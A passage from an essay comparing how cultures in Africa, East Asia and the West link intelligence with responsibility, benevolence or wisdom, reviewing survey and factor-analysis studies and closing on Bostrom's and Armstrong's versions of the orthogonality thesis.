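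An *ng'om* child is one who doesn't need reminding. This goes a step beyond the Chewa *-tumikila*, the quality of someone others can send. A child who acts without being sent must both notice what needs doing and be willing to do it, so her behaviour is evidence of both. Failures are harder to interpret. The boy with the cows in the maize may not have realized what they would do, or he may have known and preferred to play.

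The mothers also used words other than *ng'om* for some kinds of mental ability. Harkness, Super and colleagues (2009) report in *Parental Ethnotheories of Children's Learning* that the mothers' words for describing children fell into six groups. One group was about helpfulness and obedience, and included words for respectful, polite and responsible. A different group, for qualities of mind, included *ng'om*, *utat* (clever, or wise and unselfish) and *kwelat* (sharp or clever, and sometimes devious). Kipsigis speakers can thus call a child clever with a word that also suggests generosity or trickery.

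The groups overlap in meaning, however. The mothers put *kaseit* with the words for helpfulness, though it comes from a verb meaning "to understand" and describes a child who quickly understands what needs doing and does it. When they talked about *ng'om* in general terms, they recognized it as a verbal and social quality, but their clearest examples were about housework and cattle.

*Ng'om* is used only for children, so we can't tell from it how people in Kokwet would judge an adult swindler, whom they would perhaps call *kwelat*. It is also a poor guide to what they would say about any mind that had never been a child in a household. Responsibility understandably matters a great deal in a word for children. Mothers in Kokwet felt able to judge a child's personality from the age of five or six, about when they expected to send a child on an errand to a nearby homestead or shop. Younger children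 had had little chance to prove clever or dependable in ways that mattered to the household.

As Kipsigis parents came to see education as a way into paid work, they began to distinguish *ng'om en ga*, intelligent at home, from *ng'om en sukul*, intelligent at school. Super and Harkness say that people generally agreed the two were uncorrelated. Mothers explained that a child might do well at school and still often forget to be helpful and responsible at home. This was the parents' opinion, not a measurement, but it fits the Luo finding that *luoro* was not correlated with school marks.

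That is very nearly the case missing from the Chewa evidence, a pupil who passes easily but whom nobody trusts with a job. In Kokwet, people could call such a child *ng'om* if they added "at school". So *ng'om* is not a fused concept in all its uses, because some do not require responsibility at home. It may have been one earlier, since the two-part version arose only when schools gave children a second place to be intelligent. It may still be one when people use the word on its own, typically to describe behaviour at home.

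### Kenyan and German drawings of an intelligent person

All of this evidence comes from rural communities, and most of it from adults. *A cross-cultural study of implicit theories of an intelligent person* (Aljughaiman, Duan and colleagues, 2012) asked 200 seventh-grade pupils in Kenya and Germany to draw an intelligent person and then rate how typical various characteristics were of that person. Pupils in both countries tended to draw an adult. Most of the Germans and about half of the Kenyans drew a man. Both groups rated working hard as the most important characteristic, but the Kenyans gave more weight to being sociable and popular than the Germans did.

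The difference is in the direction the village studies suggest, but it supports them only weakly. A popular person isn't necessarily a responsible one. Kenya also has dozens of peoples and languages, so a result for Kenyan pupils can't confirm anything about the Luo or the Kipsigis in particular. The pupils had all spent years in classrooms where teachers praise hard work, which may be why it came first in both countries. Like other ratings of an imagined person, theirs can't distinguish a fused concept from a prototype.

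## Chinese and Japanese conceptions of an intelligent person

Most of the African evidence is about children, whereas psychologists in Taiwan and Japan asked about intelligent people in general. They also collected ratings of many more qualities, including kindness, modesty, popularity and arrogance, so their results help show whether the good conduct people associate with intelligence is a matter of morals or of manners and social skill.

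### Two studies in Taiwan

In *Taiwanese Chinese People's Conceptions of Intelligence*, Yang and Sternberg (1997) first asked people in Taiwan to describe an intelligent person. They compiled the answers into a list of 120 attributes, which two new groups then rated. One group rated how often an intelligent person shows each attribute (frequency), and the other rated how much the attribute matters to their idea of an intelligent person (importance). An attribute can rate high on frequency but low on importance. For example, many people would say that intelligent people often wear glasses, but few think that glasses are part of being intelligent.

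The frequency ratings gave five factors: general cognitive ability, interpersonal intelligence (dealing with other people), intrapersonal intelligence (understanding oneself), intellectual self-promotion and intellectual self-effacement. The importance ratings gave four: general cognitive ability, intellectual enjoyment, intellectual self-assertion, and a single factor combining interpersonal and intrapersonal intelligence.

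Chung (2009), in *Taiwanese-Chinese Immigrants' Conceptions of Intelligence*, later gave the same 120 attributes to Taiwanese people living in Canada, and her results help clarify what these names mean. Her items for general cognitive ability include learning faster than others, answering quickly and being good at abstract subjects like physics. Interpersonal intelligence includes empathy, having many friends and knowing the right way to treat people. A person with intrapersonal intelligence knows what he wants, learns from his mistakes and has his own philosophy of life.

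Self-effacement is harder to interpret. According to Chung, the strongest items in Yang and Sternberg's self-promotion and self-effacement factors included putting one's interests first, being arrogant about one's intelligence, worrying too much about unnecessary details, and being lonely and hard to understand. The first two clearly fit self-promotion. If the other two came from self-effacement, that factor was partly about being withdrawn and less about modesty than its name suggests.

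In the importance ratings, the combined interpersonal and intrapersonal factor accounted for more than 20 per cent of the variation. Chung concludes that people considered these qualities the most important in defining intelligence, but only the average ratings could show that. Large variation could even mean that people disagreed strongly about whether they matter.

### Morals, manners and self-knowledge

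Chung repeated Yang and Sternberg's analysis and found that 28 attributes were associated with interpersonal intelligence in the frequency ratings. On a generous count, six are moral: being kind, respecting others, helping them, relieving their unhappiness, being generous, and using one's wisdom to benefit oneself, others and society. Most of the rest are social skills or advantages, such as a sense of humour, leadership and knowing how to build up a reputation. One is the ability to act meekly or assertively, depending on one's goal. A confidence trickster needs this ability, and it would count as instrumental intelligence in Bostrom's sense.

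The six moral attributes still matter because some of them are about ends. A compassionate person cares about other people's suffering, usually for its own sake, so compassion is much closer to a final goal than the reliability that adults in Katete looked for. But none of the attributes in Chung's factors is about keeping promises or being trusted with errands. The nearest is that an intelligent person usually has more responsibility and a heavier workload. Taiwanese interpersonal intelligence therefore differs from the social responsibility in *nzelu*.

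Intrapersonal intelligence is mainly self-knowledge. Two of its 12 attributes in the same analysis are moral: a clear sense of right and wrong, and correct values that outside influences can't shake. But knowing right from wrong doesn't guarantee good conduct, since a swindler may know that swindling is wrong. General cognitive ability has no moral content. Intellectual enjoyment seems to be more about a person's attitude to learning, and self-assertion about their manner towards others. Self-effacement could mean modesty, which is a matter of manners, or withdrawal, which is a matter of temperament.

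Self-promotion has moral content, but it counts against a concept that joins intelligence to goodness, because putting one's own interests first is a fault and it still came from people's descriptions of an intelligent person. Another of the 120 attributes describes someone who is overwhelmed by his outstanding intelligence and uses it for harmful purposes. If being intelligent required being good, that description would be a contradiction. At least some people in Taiwan therefore had a concept of intelligence that allows for bad ends, even if others would reserve the word for people who use their ability well.

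### The same list in Canada

Chung recruited two groups of immigrants around Vancouver, 171 to rate frequency and 169 to rate importance. About half were undergraduates, and most answered in Chinese. When she first analysed their ratings as Yang and Sternberg had done, general cognitive ability, interpersonal intelligence and intrapersonal intelligence reappeared. In the importance ratings, the last two again merged into one factor, which accounted for 21 per cent of the variation, while no other factor accounted for more than about 5 per cent. Self-promotion and self-effacement did not reappear. Many of their strongest items now belonged to a factor that Chung named intellectual detachment, which combined arrogance with daydreaming and loneliness.

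She then applied a different kind of factor analysis to the same ratings, because methodologists consider it better at finding underlying factors. This time the frequency ratings gave seven factors, including self-effacement. Its items were more genuinely modest, such as taking no pride in one's talents and knowing that there is always someone more able, but it accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation.

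A factor that appears under one method of analysis but not another is weak evidence that Taiwanese people see modesty as part of intelligence. The samples were also small, with fewer than one and a half raters for each attribute, so chance can easily affect which attributes are grouped together. Chung suggests that living in Canada may have changed the immigrants' ideas, but method and chance may be enough to explain the differences from the original results. The three factors that appeared despite changes in both sample and method are more trustworthy.

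In the frequency ratings, interpersonal intelligence and general cognitive ability correlated at 0.07. A rater who thought intelligent people were often kind and sociable was hardly more likely than anyone else to think they were often quick. This resembles the Luo result, but Chung's raters were describing an imagined person instead of judging children they knew, so the correlation doesn't show whether clever people in Taiwan tend to be kind.

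The importance ratings are slight evidence that the raters held rival ideas of intelligence. The item about having a higher IQ than others loaded negatively (−0.48) on the combined interpersonal and intrapersonal factor, so people who gave more weight to helping others and understanding oneself tended, other things being equal, to give less weight to IQ. But that factor had a modest positive correlation (0.30) with general cognitive ability as a whole, so the raters who cared most about social qualities weren't dismissing mental ability in general.

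### Sociability and sympathy in Japan

In Japan, Azuma and Kashiwagi (1987), in *Descriptors for an intelligent person*, asked male and female college students, and the mothers of female students, to think of an intelligent person and rate how well each of 67 descriptions fitted. Social competence was the dominant factor in these ratings, unlike in Sternberg's American results. Takayama (1992), in *Children's Conception of Intelligence and Learning*, reports five factors in the Japanese study. The two largest were active and receptive sociability, and the other three resembled the abilities that ordinary intelligence tests measure.

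Chung's examples of the active kind include speaking well, leading and getting along well with people. Examples of the receptive kind include listening well, seeing another person's point of view and being sympathetic. Of all these, only sympathy is clearly moral. A good salesman also listens well and sees the customer's point of view, and he may use what he learns to sell her something she doesn't need.

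The students and mothers associated the receptive qualities with high intelligence especially in women. They also described intelligent women more in terms of social competence, reading and writing than they did intelligent men, and male students drew this contrast more sharply than female students. Some of the sociability in the results may therefore reflect what the students and mothers expected of women, whether intelligent or not.

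People may also have chosen someone they liked, since a friend or a favourite teacher comes to mind more easily than a brilliant enemy. If so, the person's kindness may have had nothing to do with why they considered him intelligent. Azuma, Yamanouchi and colleagues (1988) later addressed this problem in *A study for the Everyday Concept of Intelligence* by having Japanese and American students rate three people they knew: a highly intelligent man, a highly intelligent woman and someone who was not especially intelligent. The researchers could then see which traits distinguished the intelligent people. Sympathy, for example, would count only if students attributed more of it to them than to the third person. The researchers found several differences between the two countries.

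How much sociability Japanese people seem to include in intelligence also depends on which word a researcher asks about. In *「頭の良い人」の属性に関する比較文化的研究* ("A Cross-Cultural Study of the Attributes of 'Intelligent People'"), Ishida, Ogasawara and Fujinaga (1991) compared three Japanese words for "intelligent". *Kashikoi* implied sociability as well as cognitive ability, which distinguished it from *atama no yoi*, literally "having a good head".

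Ishida and her colleagues also compared ideas of intelligence in Japan, Korea, China, Taiwan, Canada and Mexico. Their five factors included "sympathy and sociability" and interpersonal competence. The four East Asian samples had similar factor structures, which differed from those of Canada and Mexico. This similarity makes it less likely that the social factors in Taiwan and Japan resulted merely from the choice of one list or one group of students, although we can't tell from the factors' names how far the social qualities were moral ones.

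### When the list comes from an intelligence test

Some other studies have found Chinese and Western ideas of intelligence to be much more alike. Chen (1994), in *Chinese and Australian Concepts of Intelligence*, asked Taiwanese and Australian students to rate how relevant items from two intelligence tests were to measuring intelligence. The ratings fell into three factors, all cognitive: verbal reasoning, rote memory and an ability that did not involve reasoning. The two groups' concepts of intelligence had much the same structure.

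But the students could rate only the items they were given, and a list of puzzles and memory tasks can't produce a moral factor, even if every rater believes that intelligence requires compassion. Their agreement about which tasks belong in an intelligence test doesn't show that they agree about who is intelligent. Chen herself argues that Western methods of measuring intelligence are far from satisfactory for Chinese people.

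An earlier study in Hong Kong, *Concepts of Intelligence* (1988), supports this explanation. It used items from four intelligence tests and compared Chinese university students from Chinese-style and English-style schools. The two main factors were verbal and non-verbal reasoning, with a small third factor for social skills. The students rated non-verbal reasoning as most relevant to intelligence, followed by verbal reasoning and social skills, and then by numerical skill and the ability to retrieve information from memory. They therefore treated social items as relevant to intelligence once a few were available. However, a test question can at most show whether someone understands a social situation, not whether they would behave well in it.

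Yang and Sternberg's list contained dozens of social attributes, which made a large social factor more likely, so the size of that factor can't be compared directly with that of a factor from a list of test items. But their list has the advantage that it came from Taiwanese people's own descriptions.

### Wisdom, benevolence and humility in the classics

Yang and Sternberg connect Taiwanese ideas of intelligence with Confucianism and Taoism. The central Confucian words are *zhi*, which covers both wisdom and intelligence, and *ren*, usually translated as "benevolence" or "humaneness". In *Wisdom as Perfect Intelligence* (2022), Yang, Chang and Huang trace both words through Chinese history. In the *Analects*, the collection of Confucius's sayings, *zhi* is the ability to make clear judgements, and Confucius also uses the word to rank people by mental ability. *Ren* is a separate virtue, which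 he explains as not imposing on others what you don't want for yourself.

In one passage of the *Analects*, a man who has *zhi* (wisdom) without *ren* (benevolence) eventually loses whatever he attains through his wisdom. So Confucius thought such a man could exist and even succeed for a while. *Confucian conceptions of human intelligence* (Pang, Esping and Plucker, 2017) likewise finds mostly cognitive qualities in his view of intelligence, such as problem-solving, verbal fluency and flexible thinking, along with self-knowledge and the ability to recognize intelligence in others.

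Mencius, in the fourth century BCE, tied wisdom more closely to morals. He argued that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel compassion, and that this feeling is the beginning of *ren* (humaneness). Likewise, the sense of right and wrong is the beginning of *zhi* (wisdom). Liu, in *To Become a Filial Son, a Loyal Subject, or a Humane Person?*, stresses that Mencius meant moral judgement with an emotional side, rather than the reasoning by which people acquire knowledge of the world. On this account, someone with no moral sense can't be wise, but might still be excellent at predicting and planning, which are different abilities from the one Mencius described.

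Later Confucians linked benevolence (*ren*) and wisdom even more closely. In the twelfth century, Zhu Xi wrote that benevolence includes wisdom. About three centuries later, Wang Yangming held that people who claim to know what is right but don't act on it do not yet know it, so a swindler does not yet know that swindling is wrong. In the eighteenth century, Dai Zhen reversed Zhu Xi's order and suggested that benevolence is hidden within wisdom.

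Classical Chinese philosophers also used one word, *xin*, for the organ that both thinks and feels. *Mind (Heart-Mind) in Chinese Philosophy*, an article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists understanding, knowing, emotion and desire among its functions. This may have made it natural to discuss wisdom and benevolence together. It doesn't mean that anyone who thinks well also has good desires, because an organ can perform one function well and another badly.

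Other schools were more suspicious of intelligence. The *Han Feizi*, a work of the Legalists, who trusted strict laws and harsh punishments more than morality, describes subjects selling their intellectual abilities while kings sell official posts. The Taoist *Tao Te Ching* associates the arrival of knowledge and wisdom with hypocrisy. Its speaker says he has the mind of a fool, and its sage stays in the background yet finds himself in the foreground. Yang and her co-authors speculate that Taoist humility is the source of self-effacement in the modern results. But Taoist humility isn't simply a moral virtue, because the sage benefits from staying in the background.

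These texts can't show what people in Taiwan believe today. The tradition is also so large and varied that a researcher can find a passage to match almost any factor. Chung, for example, links the factor for doing better than others to a saying in which Confucius praises a pupil who hears one thing and understands ten.

The list of 120 attributes is better evidence, because some of its wording closely matches the classics. One attribute is following one's heart's desires without violating moral principles, which Confucius said he could do at seventy. Another is worrying before the whole world worries and rejoicing only after it has rejoiced, a famous line by the eleventh-century official Fan Zhongyan. Some of the people who described an intelligent person evidently had these texts in mind. But students in Taiwan read the classics from elementary school to college, and a person may quote a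 line from school without using it to judge colleagues.

Chung measured how strongly the immigrants identified with Taiwanese and with Canadian culture. In the frequency ratings, interpersonal intelligence and self-effacement correlated with identifying with Canadian rather than Taiwanese culture, at about 0.2 for each. Chung found these weak correlations surprising. They count against the idea that the two qualities came simply from the Confucian and Taoist heritage, which would predict a correlation with Taiwanese identity.

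A study in Singapore raises a similar difficulty. Nevo and Khader (1995), in *Cross-cultural, gender, and age differences in Singaporean mothers' conceptions of children's intelligence*, had 708 Chinese, Malay and Indian mothers rate how typical 55 kinds of behaviour were of an intelligent child. The factors underlying their ratings were very similar in all three groups. According to Chung, one factor was disciplined conduct, which sounds Confucian, but few Malay or Indian families had brought up their children on Confucius. Living in the same city may explain the mothers' agreement better than Confucianism does.

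### Intelligence, wisdom and the Chinese names for AI

In Taiwan, the Chinese name for artificial intelligence is *rengong zhihui*, which could also mean "artificial wisdom", since *zhihui* is the ordinary word for wisdom. The usual name in mainland China is *rengong zhineng*, where *neng* means "ability". A reader might conclude that people in Taiwan expect AI to be wise, while people on the mainland expect it only to be capable.

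Other uses of *zhihui* make this doubtful. Yang and her colleagues point out that a smartphone in Taiwan is called a *zhihui* phone and that intellectual property is called *zhihui* property. People can use the first name without thinking that a phone is wise. When psychologists brought the Wechsler intelligence tests to Taiwan in the 1960s and 1970s, they first translated "intelligence" as *zhihui*, but later translators of IQ tests used *zhili*, "the power of *zhi*". The meaning of *zhihui* has also changed. In texts from before the Chinese empire, it probably meant little more than high mental ability. Its loftier sense owes much to Buddhist writers, who used it for enlightenment.

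People in Taiwan distinguish intelligence from wisdom. In an earlier study by Yang, their ideas of wisdom fell into four factors: competence and knowledge, benevolence and compassion, openness and profundity, and modesty and unobtrusiveness. Benevolence did not form its own factor in the study of intelligence. When Yang interviewed people about the difference between intelligence and wisdom, the most common answer was the phrase "little intelligence, great wisdom".

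Before Yang left Taiwan to study in the United States, she assumed that anyone with enough intelligence would see the benefit, and so the necessity, of doing good, and that more intelligent people should therefore do more good. She was shocked to learn that many people in the West think intelligence has nothing to do with morality. Most members of her research group in Taiwan were just as shocked when she told them. Their assumption is closer to a denial of the orthogonality thesis than anything in the ratings, because it is a claim that understanding leads people to good goals, not a claim about the meaning of a word.

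Yang and her colleagues then asked 148 Taiwanese students how intelligence (*congming*, the everyday word for "intelligent") differs from wisdom (*zhihui*). About two thirds said that wisdom comes from experience, and more than half connected intelligence with innate ability. Nobody described wise people negatively, but 57 students (38 per cent) described intelligent people as conceited, short-sighted, quick-tempered, too smart for their own good or interested in profit. Nearly all the students wanted to be wise, but a quarter had little or no wish to be intelligent.

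Yang and her colleagues assume that people naturally use intelligence for good, and they acknowledge that not all the students agreed. They still conclude that young Taiwanese see wisdom as perfect intelligence, which is a generous reading of the answers. Only 18 students said that intelligence is a component of wisdom, while 22 said that a person can have either quality without the other. The question may have exaggerated the contrast, since students asked how two kinds of people differ will look for faults in one of them. But a student who thought that being *congming* required good motives would hardly have named greed for profit as a typical fault of intelligent people.

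## Whether the difference is cultural, and whether ability and good conduct go together in people

*Intelligence in Worldwide Perspective* (2019), a review of research from many countries, concludes that people around the world include both cognitive and social-emotional competence in intelligence, but that people in Asia, Africa and South America generally emphasize its social, emotional and moral side more than Western Europeans and North Americans do. On this account the difference is one of degree, and smaller than Yang's shock at Western views suggests. It may not be entirely cultural, since the African villagers in these studies also differed from the Americans in schooling and occupation.

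### Intelligence and wisdom in the United States

In the 1981 study that yielded factors for problem-solving, verbal ability and social competence, Sternberg and his colleagues questioned both laypeople and experts on intelligence, and the two groups gave surprisingly similar answers. Four years later, Sternberg compared "intelligent" with "wise", which has a stronger moral side. His New Haven raters scored each of 156 behaviours for how typical it was of an ideally intelligent person and, separately, of an ideally wise one. The average ratings for intelligence and wisdom correlated at 0.75, so a behaviour typical of an intelligent person was usually typical of a wise one too. Professors did the same for behaviours in their own fields, and the correlation ranged from 0.78 in art to 0.42 in philosophy. These correlations were calculated across behaviours rather than people, so they don't show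 how often intelligent people are wise.

Sternberg then gave 40 Yale students the 40 behaviours that laypeople had rated most typical of each quality, without telling them what the behaviours had in common. The students sorted them into piles according to which were likely to occur together in one person. Sternberg used a statistical program to turn the piles into a map, with behaviours that students often grouped together placed close to each other. The main dimension of the map for wisdom ran from reasoning (having a logical mind, solving problems well) to what Sternberg called sagacity (showing concern for others, being fair, listening well). Americans evidently expect a wise person to show both kinds of behaviour, but the students didn't assume that a logical person would also be considerate.

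The map for intelligence had no such moral end. Sternberg lists 38 of its 40 behaviours, and none is about being kind, fair or dependable. The closest is listening to all sides of an issue.

So English speakers do have a word that joins ability to goodness, "wise". Serpell describes *nzelu* as including wisdom as well as cleverness and responsibility, so a researcher who compared it with "wisdom" would probably find a smaller difference between the Chewa and the Americans than one who compared it with "intelligence". Neither translation is exact. Americans considered age, maturity or long experience typical of a wise person, but a Chewa girl of eight can have *nzelu*.

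### How people in twelve countries judge wisdom

If people everywhere have a concept like "wise", cultures may differ mainly in which word they use for it. *Dimensions of wisdom perception across twelve countries on five continents* (Rudnev, Barrett and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of about 2,650 people, including university students in Canada and Peru and Zulu speakers in South Africa. Participants imagined several people, including a scientist, a doctor, a teacher, a politician, a 12-year-old, a 75-year-old and themselves, facing a difficult choice with no clear right answer. They compared one of these people with each of the others on 19 characteristics, such as thinking logically or caring for others' feelings, and then rated how wise each one was.

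The comparisons produced the same two factors in all eight regions that Rudnev and colleagues distinguished. The first, reflective orientation, combines logical thinking with self-control and the use of past experience. The second, socio-emotional awareness, combines care for others' feelings with attention to their views and a readiness to admit being wrong. Participants gave the highest wisdom ratings to people who seemed high in both.

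Reflection, however, correlated more strongly with the wisdom ratings (0.47) than socio-emotional awareness did (0.23). Among people who seemed equally reflective, participants on average rated the more caring ones as slightly less wise. For example, they considered the scientist and the teacher about equally reflective and the teacher more aware of feelings, but rated the scientist wiser.

Participants who considered someone reflective usually considered that person caring too (the two factors correlated at 0.69). Even if caring had no bearing on wisdom, it would therefore correlate with wisdom at about 0.47 × 0.69 = 0.32. The actual correlation is lower, so the analysis gives caring a small negative weight. Rudnev and colleagues suggest this is because people may admire someone who gives money away indiscriminately without thinking him wise.

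The negative weight appeared in India, China, South Africa, Slovakia, and Korea and Japan (which the researchers combined), but not reliably in North America, South America or Morocco. This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if Westerners valued cleverness and everyone else valued kindness. But it doesn't follow that Indians value kindness less than Canadians do. Participants' judgements of reflection and caring were also most closely correlated in the five regions with a negative weight (0.75 or more), which makes it hard to estimate each one's separate contribution.

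Rudnev and colleagues asked about wisdom rather than intelligence, and caring about people's feelings isn't the same as coming back from an errand. All the participants also judged people on the same list of characteristics, which the researchers acknowledge may have made the cultures look more alike than they are.

### Copying a necklace in Vanuatu and Texas

Adults in two countries differed much more when researchers asked them which of two children was smart. Clegg, Wen and Legare, in *Is non-conformity WEIRD?*, showed videos to 64 adults on Tanna, an island in Vanuatu, and 64 in Austin, Texas. ("WEIRD" is psychologists' abbreviation for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.) In the videos, a woman made a necklace and included useless steps, such as touching each bead to her forehead before threading it. One girl then copied everything the woman had done. Another left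 out the useless steps and put all the beads on the string.

When the girls were from their own country, 87.5 per cent of adults on Tanna chose the exact copier as the smart one, compared with 18.8 per cent in Austin. Adults on Tanna praised her for following "the way the big one made it", while some in Austin praised the other girl for thinking "outside of the box". The researchers also asked which girl was well-behaved. Counting the videos from both countries, 75 per cent of adults on Tanna chose the copier as smart and 83 per cent chose her as well-behaved, so most must have chosen her for both. In Austin, about 39 per cent chose the other girl as smart but only 5 per cent chose her as well-behaved, so at least a third of adults there did not choose the same girl for both.

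The adults on Tanna may still have had separate concepts of ability and good behaviour. Copying a new sequence exactly takes attention and memory, so they could have seen it as a sign of both, for different reasons. Neither girl did anything to show whether others could depend on her.

Clegg and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 329 Americans. Of those who watched American children, about half chose the child who copied as the smart one. The two American samples differed by about 32 percentage points, nearly as much as the online sample differed from the islanders (37 points).

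### Schooling and occupation

Nearly all adults in Austin had been to college, whereas most adults on Tanna have no formal education beyond primary school. Perhaps schooling, and the kind of work it leads to, does more than culture to lead people to separate cleverness from good conduct. The Kipsigis distinction between intelligence at home and intelligence at school fits this idea, because it arose with schooling.

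*Respect is an Investment* (Jukes, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2018) mentions a similar divide in Uganda. The psychologist Wober had asked Baganda people to rate *obugezi*, their nearest word to "intelligence", on scales between opposites such as "slow" and "fast". Rural people rated it as relatively slow, and urban schoolteachers as relatively fast. Villagers also associated intelligence with being careful. Both groups were Baganda, so a difference between peoples can't explain the result. The ratings suggest that schooling or city life can change people's idea of intelligence. They don't show that either removes responsibility from it, because a dishonest person can also be slow and careful.

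Jukes and colleagues held group discussions with 95 parents and interviewed 27 teachers in Mtwara, a farming region in southern Tanzania. They asked which qualities the adults wanted children to develop and which ones help a child to succeed at school. Ten groups of parents and 21 teachers then named the most important qualities. Eight of the groups but only three of the teachers included obedience. Eight teachers and no groups included curiosity, while four groups and no teachers included trustworthiness. Only one teacher, and no group of parents, included cleverness. The adults said that children should follow only "positive" instructions, so by obedience they did not mean doing whatever one is told.

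These answers are about what adults value in children, not what they call intelligent. A mother may want an obedient child above all and still think the curious boy next door is more intelligent. The teachers also differed from the parents in more than schooling. Many came from other parts of the country, and their job gave them a reason to value curiosity.

Jukes later found a related contrast in children themselves. *Localizing Development*, his essay for RTI, the American research institute where he works, reports that children from educated families in towns were more often curious than rural children, but less often obedient and good at controlling their emotions. He thinks families prepare children for the lives they expect them to lead. In a small farming community, people work in family groups, and losing one's temper can destroy a relationship that everyone needs. In a town, curiosity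 can lead to a job, and many dealings are with strangers.

Schooling can't be the whole explanation, though. Among the Americans online, those with no more than a high school education were not significantly more likely than college graduates to call the copier smart, and they were significantly less likely to do so than the adults on Tanna. The members of Yang's research group in Taiwan were highly educated, yet most of them assumed that intelligence makes people do good. Views also vary among parents in Africa. In *Global minds*, caregivers in Ghana mentioned early school skills, such as writing, as signs of a smart child.

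A mixed explanation fits this evidence best. Farm work gives parents a strong reason to care whether a child is reliable, and schools give them a second standard for judging the child. Neither explains why highly educated people in Taiwan and the United States disagree about whether intelligence is related to morality, so culture probably has some influence of its own.

### The halo effect

All these studies record people's opinions, and people can believe that ability and goodness go together even when they don't. One cause is the halo effect. An adult in Katete might have called a girl both quick and trustworthy simply because they were fond of her. A researcher who saw many such judgements could wrongly conclude that the adults had a concept joining the two qualities.

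In the study by Rudnev and colleagues, ratings of reflection and socio-emotional awareness had a correlation of 0.69, ranging from 0.33 in Morocco to 0.88 in India. The researchers think a halo effect may lie behind this, because participants may have formed an overall impression of each person and paid little attention to the characteristic they were rating. Some of the correlation may be accurate, since a 12-year-old is probably less reflective than a teacher and less aware of other people's feelings. To check this, the researchers left out participants' ratings of themselves and of the people described by age. The correlation fell only slightly, to between 0.63 and 0.68.

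A halo effect explains how people judge individuals better than it explains what their words mean. The Lozi informants who mentioned errands were describing an ideally intelligent person, not judging a particular child they might be fond of. But the effect might slowly influence a language. If villagers constantly see both cleverness and goodness in the neighbours they like, they may come to use one word for both, and that word would reflect their bias rather than a fact about their neighbours.

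### What a correlation means for two people

To avoid the halo effect, a researcher can measure ability with a test and get evidence of conduct from someone who doesn't know the scores. The correlation between the two is easier to understand as the chance that, of two people picked at random, the abler one is also the better behaved.

If both qualities follow a bell curve, the probability that the abler of two randomly chosen people is also the better behaved is ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, where *r* is the correlation between the qualities and arcsin(*r*) is the angle, in radians, whose sine is *r*. For a correlation of 0.2, this is about 56 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if the qualities are unrelated.

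| Correlation | How often the abler of two people is also the better behaved |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 53% |
| 0.2 | 56% |
| 0.3 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.7 | 75% |

Given the correlation of 0.69 in the wisdom study, someone who saw people as the participants did would expect the more reflective of two people to be the more considerate one about 74 per cent of the time.

In a small part of Sternberg's study, thirty adults from the New Haven area took a non-verbal intelligence test and rated how characteristic the various behaviours were of them. Sternberg then used the earlier ratings to calculate how closely each person resembled the ideal intelligent person and the ideal wise person. Resemblance to the intelligent ideal correlated with the test scores at 0.48. For the wise ideal, which includes fairness and concern for others, the correlation was −0.01. So if we pick two people at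 random, the one with the higher score will be closer to the wise ideal only about half the time.

With only 30 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.37 to 0.35, which corresponds to between 38 and 61 per cent. The wise ideal also includes good reasoning, so it is a poor measure of conduct alone, and people may describe themselves too favourably. In the Luo result, which doesn't depend on self-description, a child's reputation for respect and sharing also had no detectable correlation with test scores.

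Sternberg also describes a study in which the psychologist MacKinnon had architects choose adjectives to describe themselves. The words that best distinguished the less creative architects from the most creative ones included "responsible", "sincere", "reliable" and "dependable", but also "clear-thinking" and "logical". The study does not show that intelligence and responsibility conflict, because the less creative architects did not describe themselves as weaker thinkers, and creativity is a different ability from the one that intelligence tests measure.

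### Why the correlation is hard to measure

None of these results is based on a record of what people did. A researcher could compare intelligence scores with criminal records, but records depend on who gets caught. Suppose 20 of 100 people with high scores are thieves, and so are 20 of 100 people with low scores. If the police catch five of the high-scoring thieves and ten of the low-scoring ones, the records will show twice as many thieves among the low scorers. An anonymous questionnaire about stealing avoids this problem, but it relies on thieves to tell the truth.

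Schooling can link ability to better or worse conduct. Jukes and colleagues cite research in Zambia in which girls' social responsibility predicted their long-term success at school better than their cognitive ability did. If responsible girls stay at school longer, and school teaches them some of what intelligence tests cover, they will score higher even though ability did not make them responsible. In the Gambia, however, people saw children who had dropped out of primary school as less respectful and obedient than children who had never enrolled.

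Jukes and colleagues report that poorer children in Zambia were better than wealthier ones at waiting for a reward, perhaps because rural children are more used to obeying adults. Poor rural children also did better on a test of attention, but not on the other tests. Wealthier children can thus score higher on most tests while showing less of the patience that adults like to see.

An invented example shows how ignoring wealth can mislead. Suppose that among 100 wealthy children, 80 score high on a test and 20 are obedient, while among 100 poor children, 20 score high and 80 are obedient. Suppose also that obedience is unrelated to scores within each group. Then a fifth of the 80 wealthy high scorers are obedient, as are four fifths of the 20 poor high scorers, which makes 16 children from each group. So 32 of the 100 high scorers are obedient, compared with 68 of the 100 low scorers. A researcher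 who ignored wealth would conclude that clever children tend to be disobedient, although cleverness makes no difference in either group.

Personality questionnaires have a different weakness, which is that they rely on people to rate their own kindness or honesty. Rudnev's participants rated themselves as less reflective than most of the nine other people they judged, but as more socio-emotionally aware than six of the nine, including the doctor and the scientist. If people generally overrate their own kindness, their answers are a poor guide to who is kind.

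Tests of moral reasoning rely less on what people say about themselves. Typically, a person reads about a dilemma and explains what someone facing it ought to do, and the examiner scores the reasons. But someone with a large vocabulary and practice in argument can give better reasons without treating people any better. The same skills raise scores on many intelligence tests, so a correlation between moral reasoning scores and intelligence scores could arise simply because both partly measure verbal skill.

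## Versions of the orthogonality thesis and the arguments for them

Suppose a researcher overcame these difficulties and found that intelligence and good conduct correlate at 0.5 in people. Bostrom could accept this, because he claims only that very intelligent agents with bad goals are possible, and a correlation of 0.5 is compatible with many such agents. The finding would count against the view that intelligence and goals are unrelated. Both views are called the "orthogonality thesis", and the arguments for one may not support the other.

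### Possible, buildable and likely

Bostrom argues for the possibility version of the thesis, which is that highly intelligent agents with almost any final goal could exist. He adds in a footnote that giving a superintelligent machine some chosen goal might still be hard in practice, even for people who knew how to make it intelligent.

Stuart Armstrong, who worked at the same Oxford institute, defends a narrower claim in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally, and he excludes two kinds of goal. The first kind refers to the agent's own intelligence. An agent that wanted above all to be much less efficient might start out brilliant, but it would not stay that way, and it is hard to see how it could have become brilliant. The second kind is too complex to use. An agent that needed twenty years each time it checked what its goal was could not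 act intelligently on any reasonable timescale. Armstrong allows impossible goals, since a mathematician can work hard and cleverly to prove that classical logic is inconsistent, even if it isn't.

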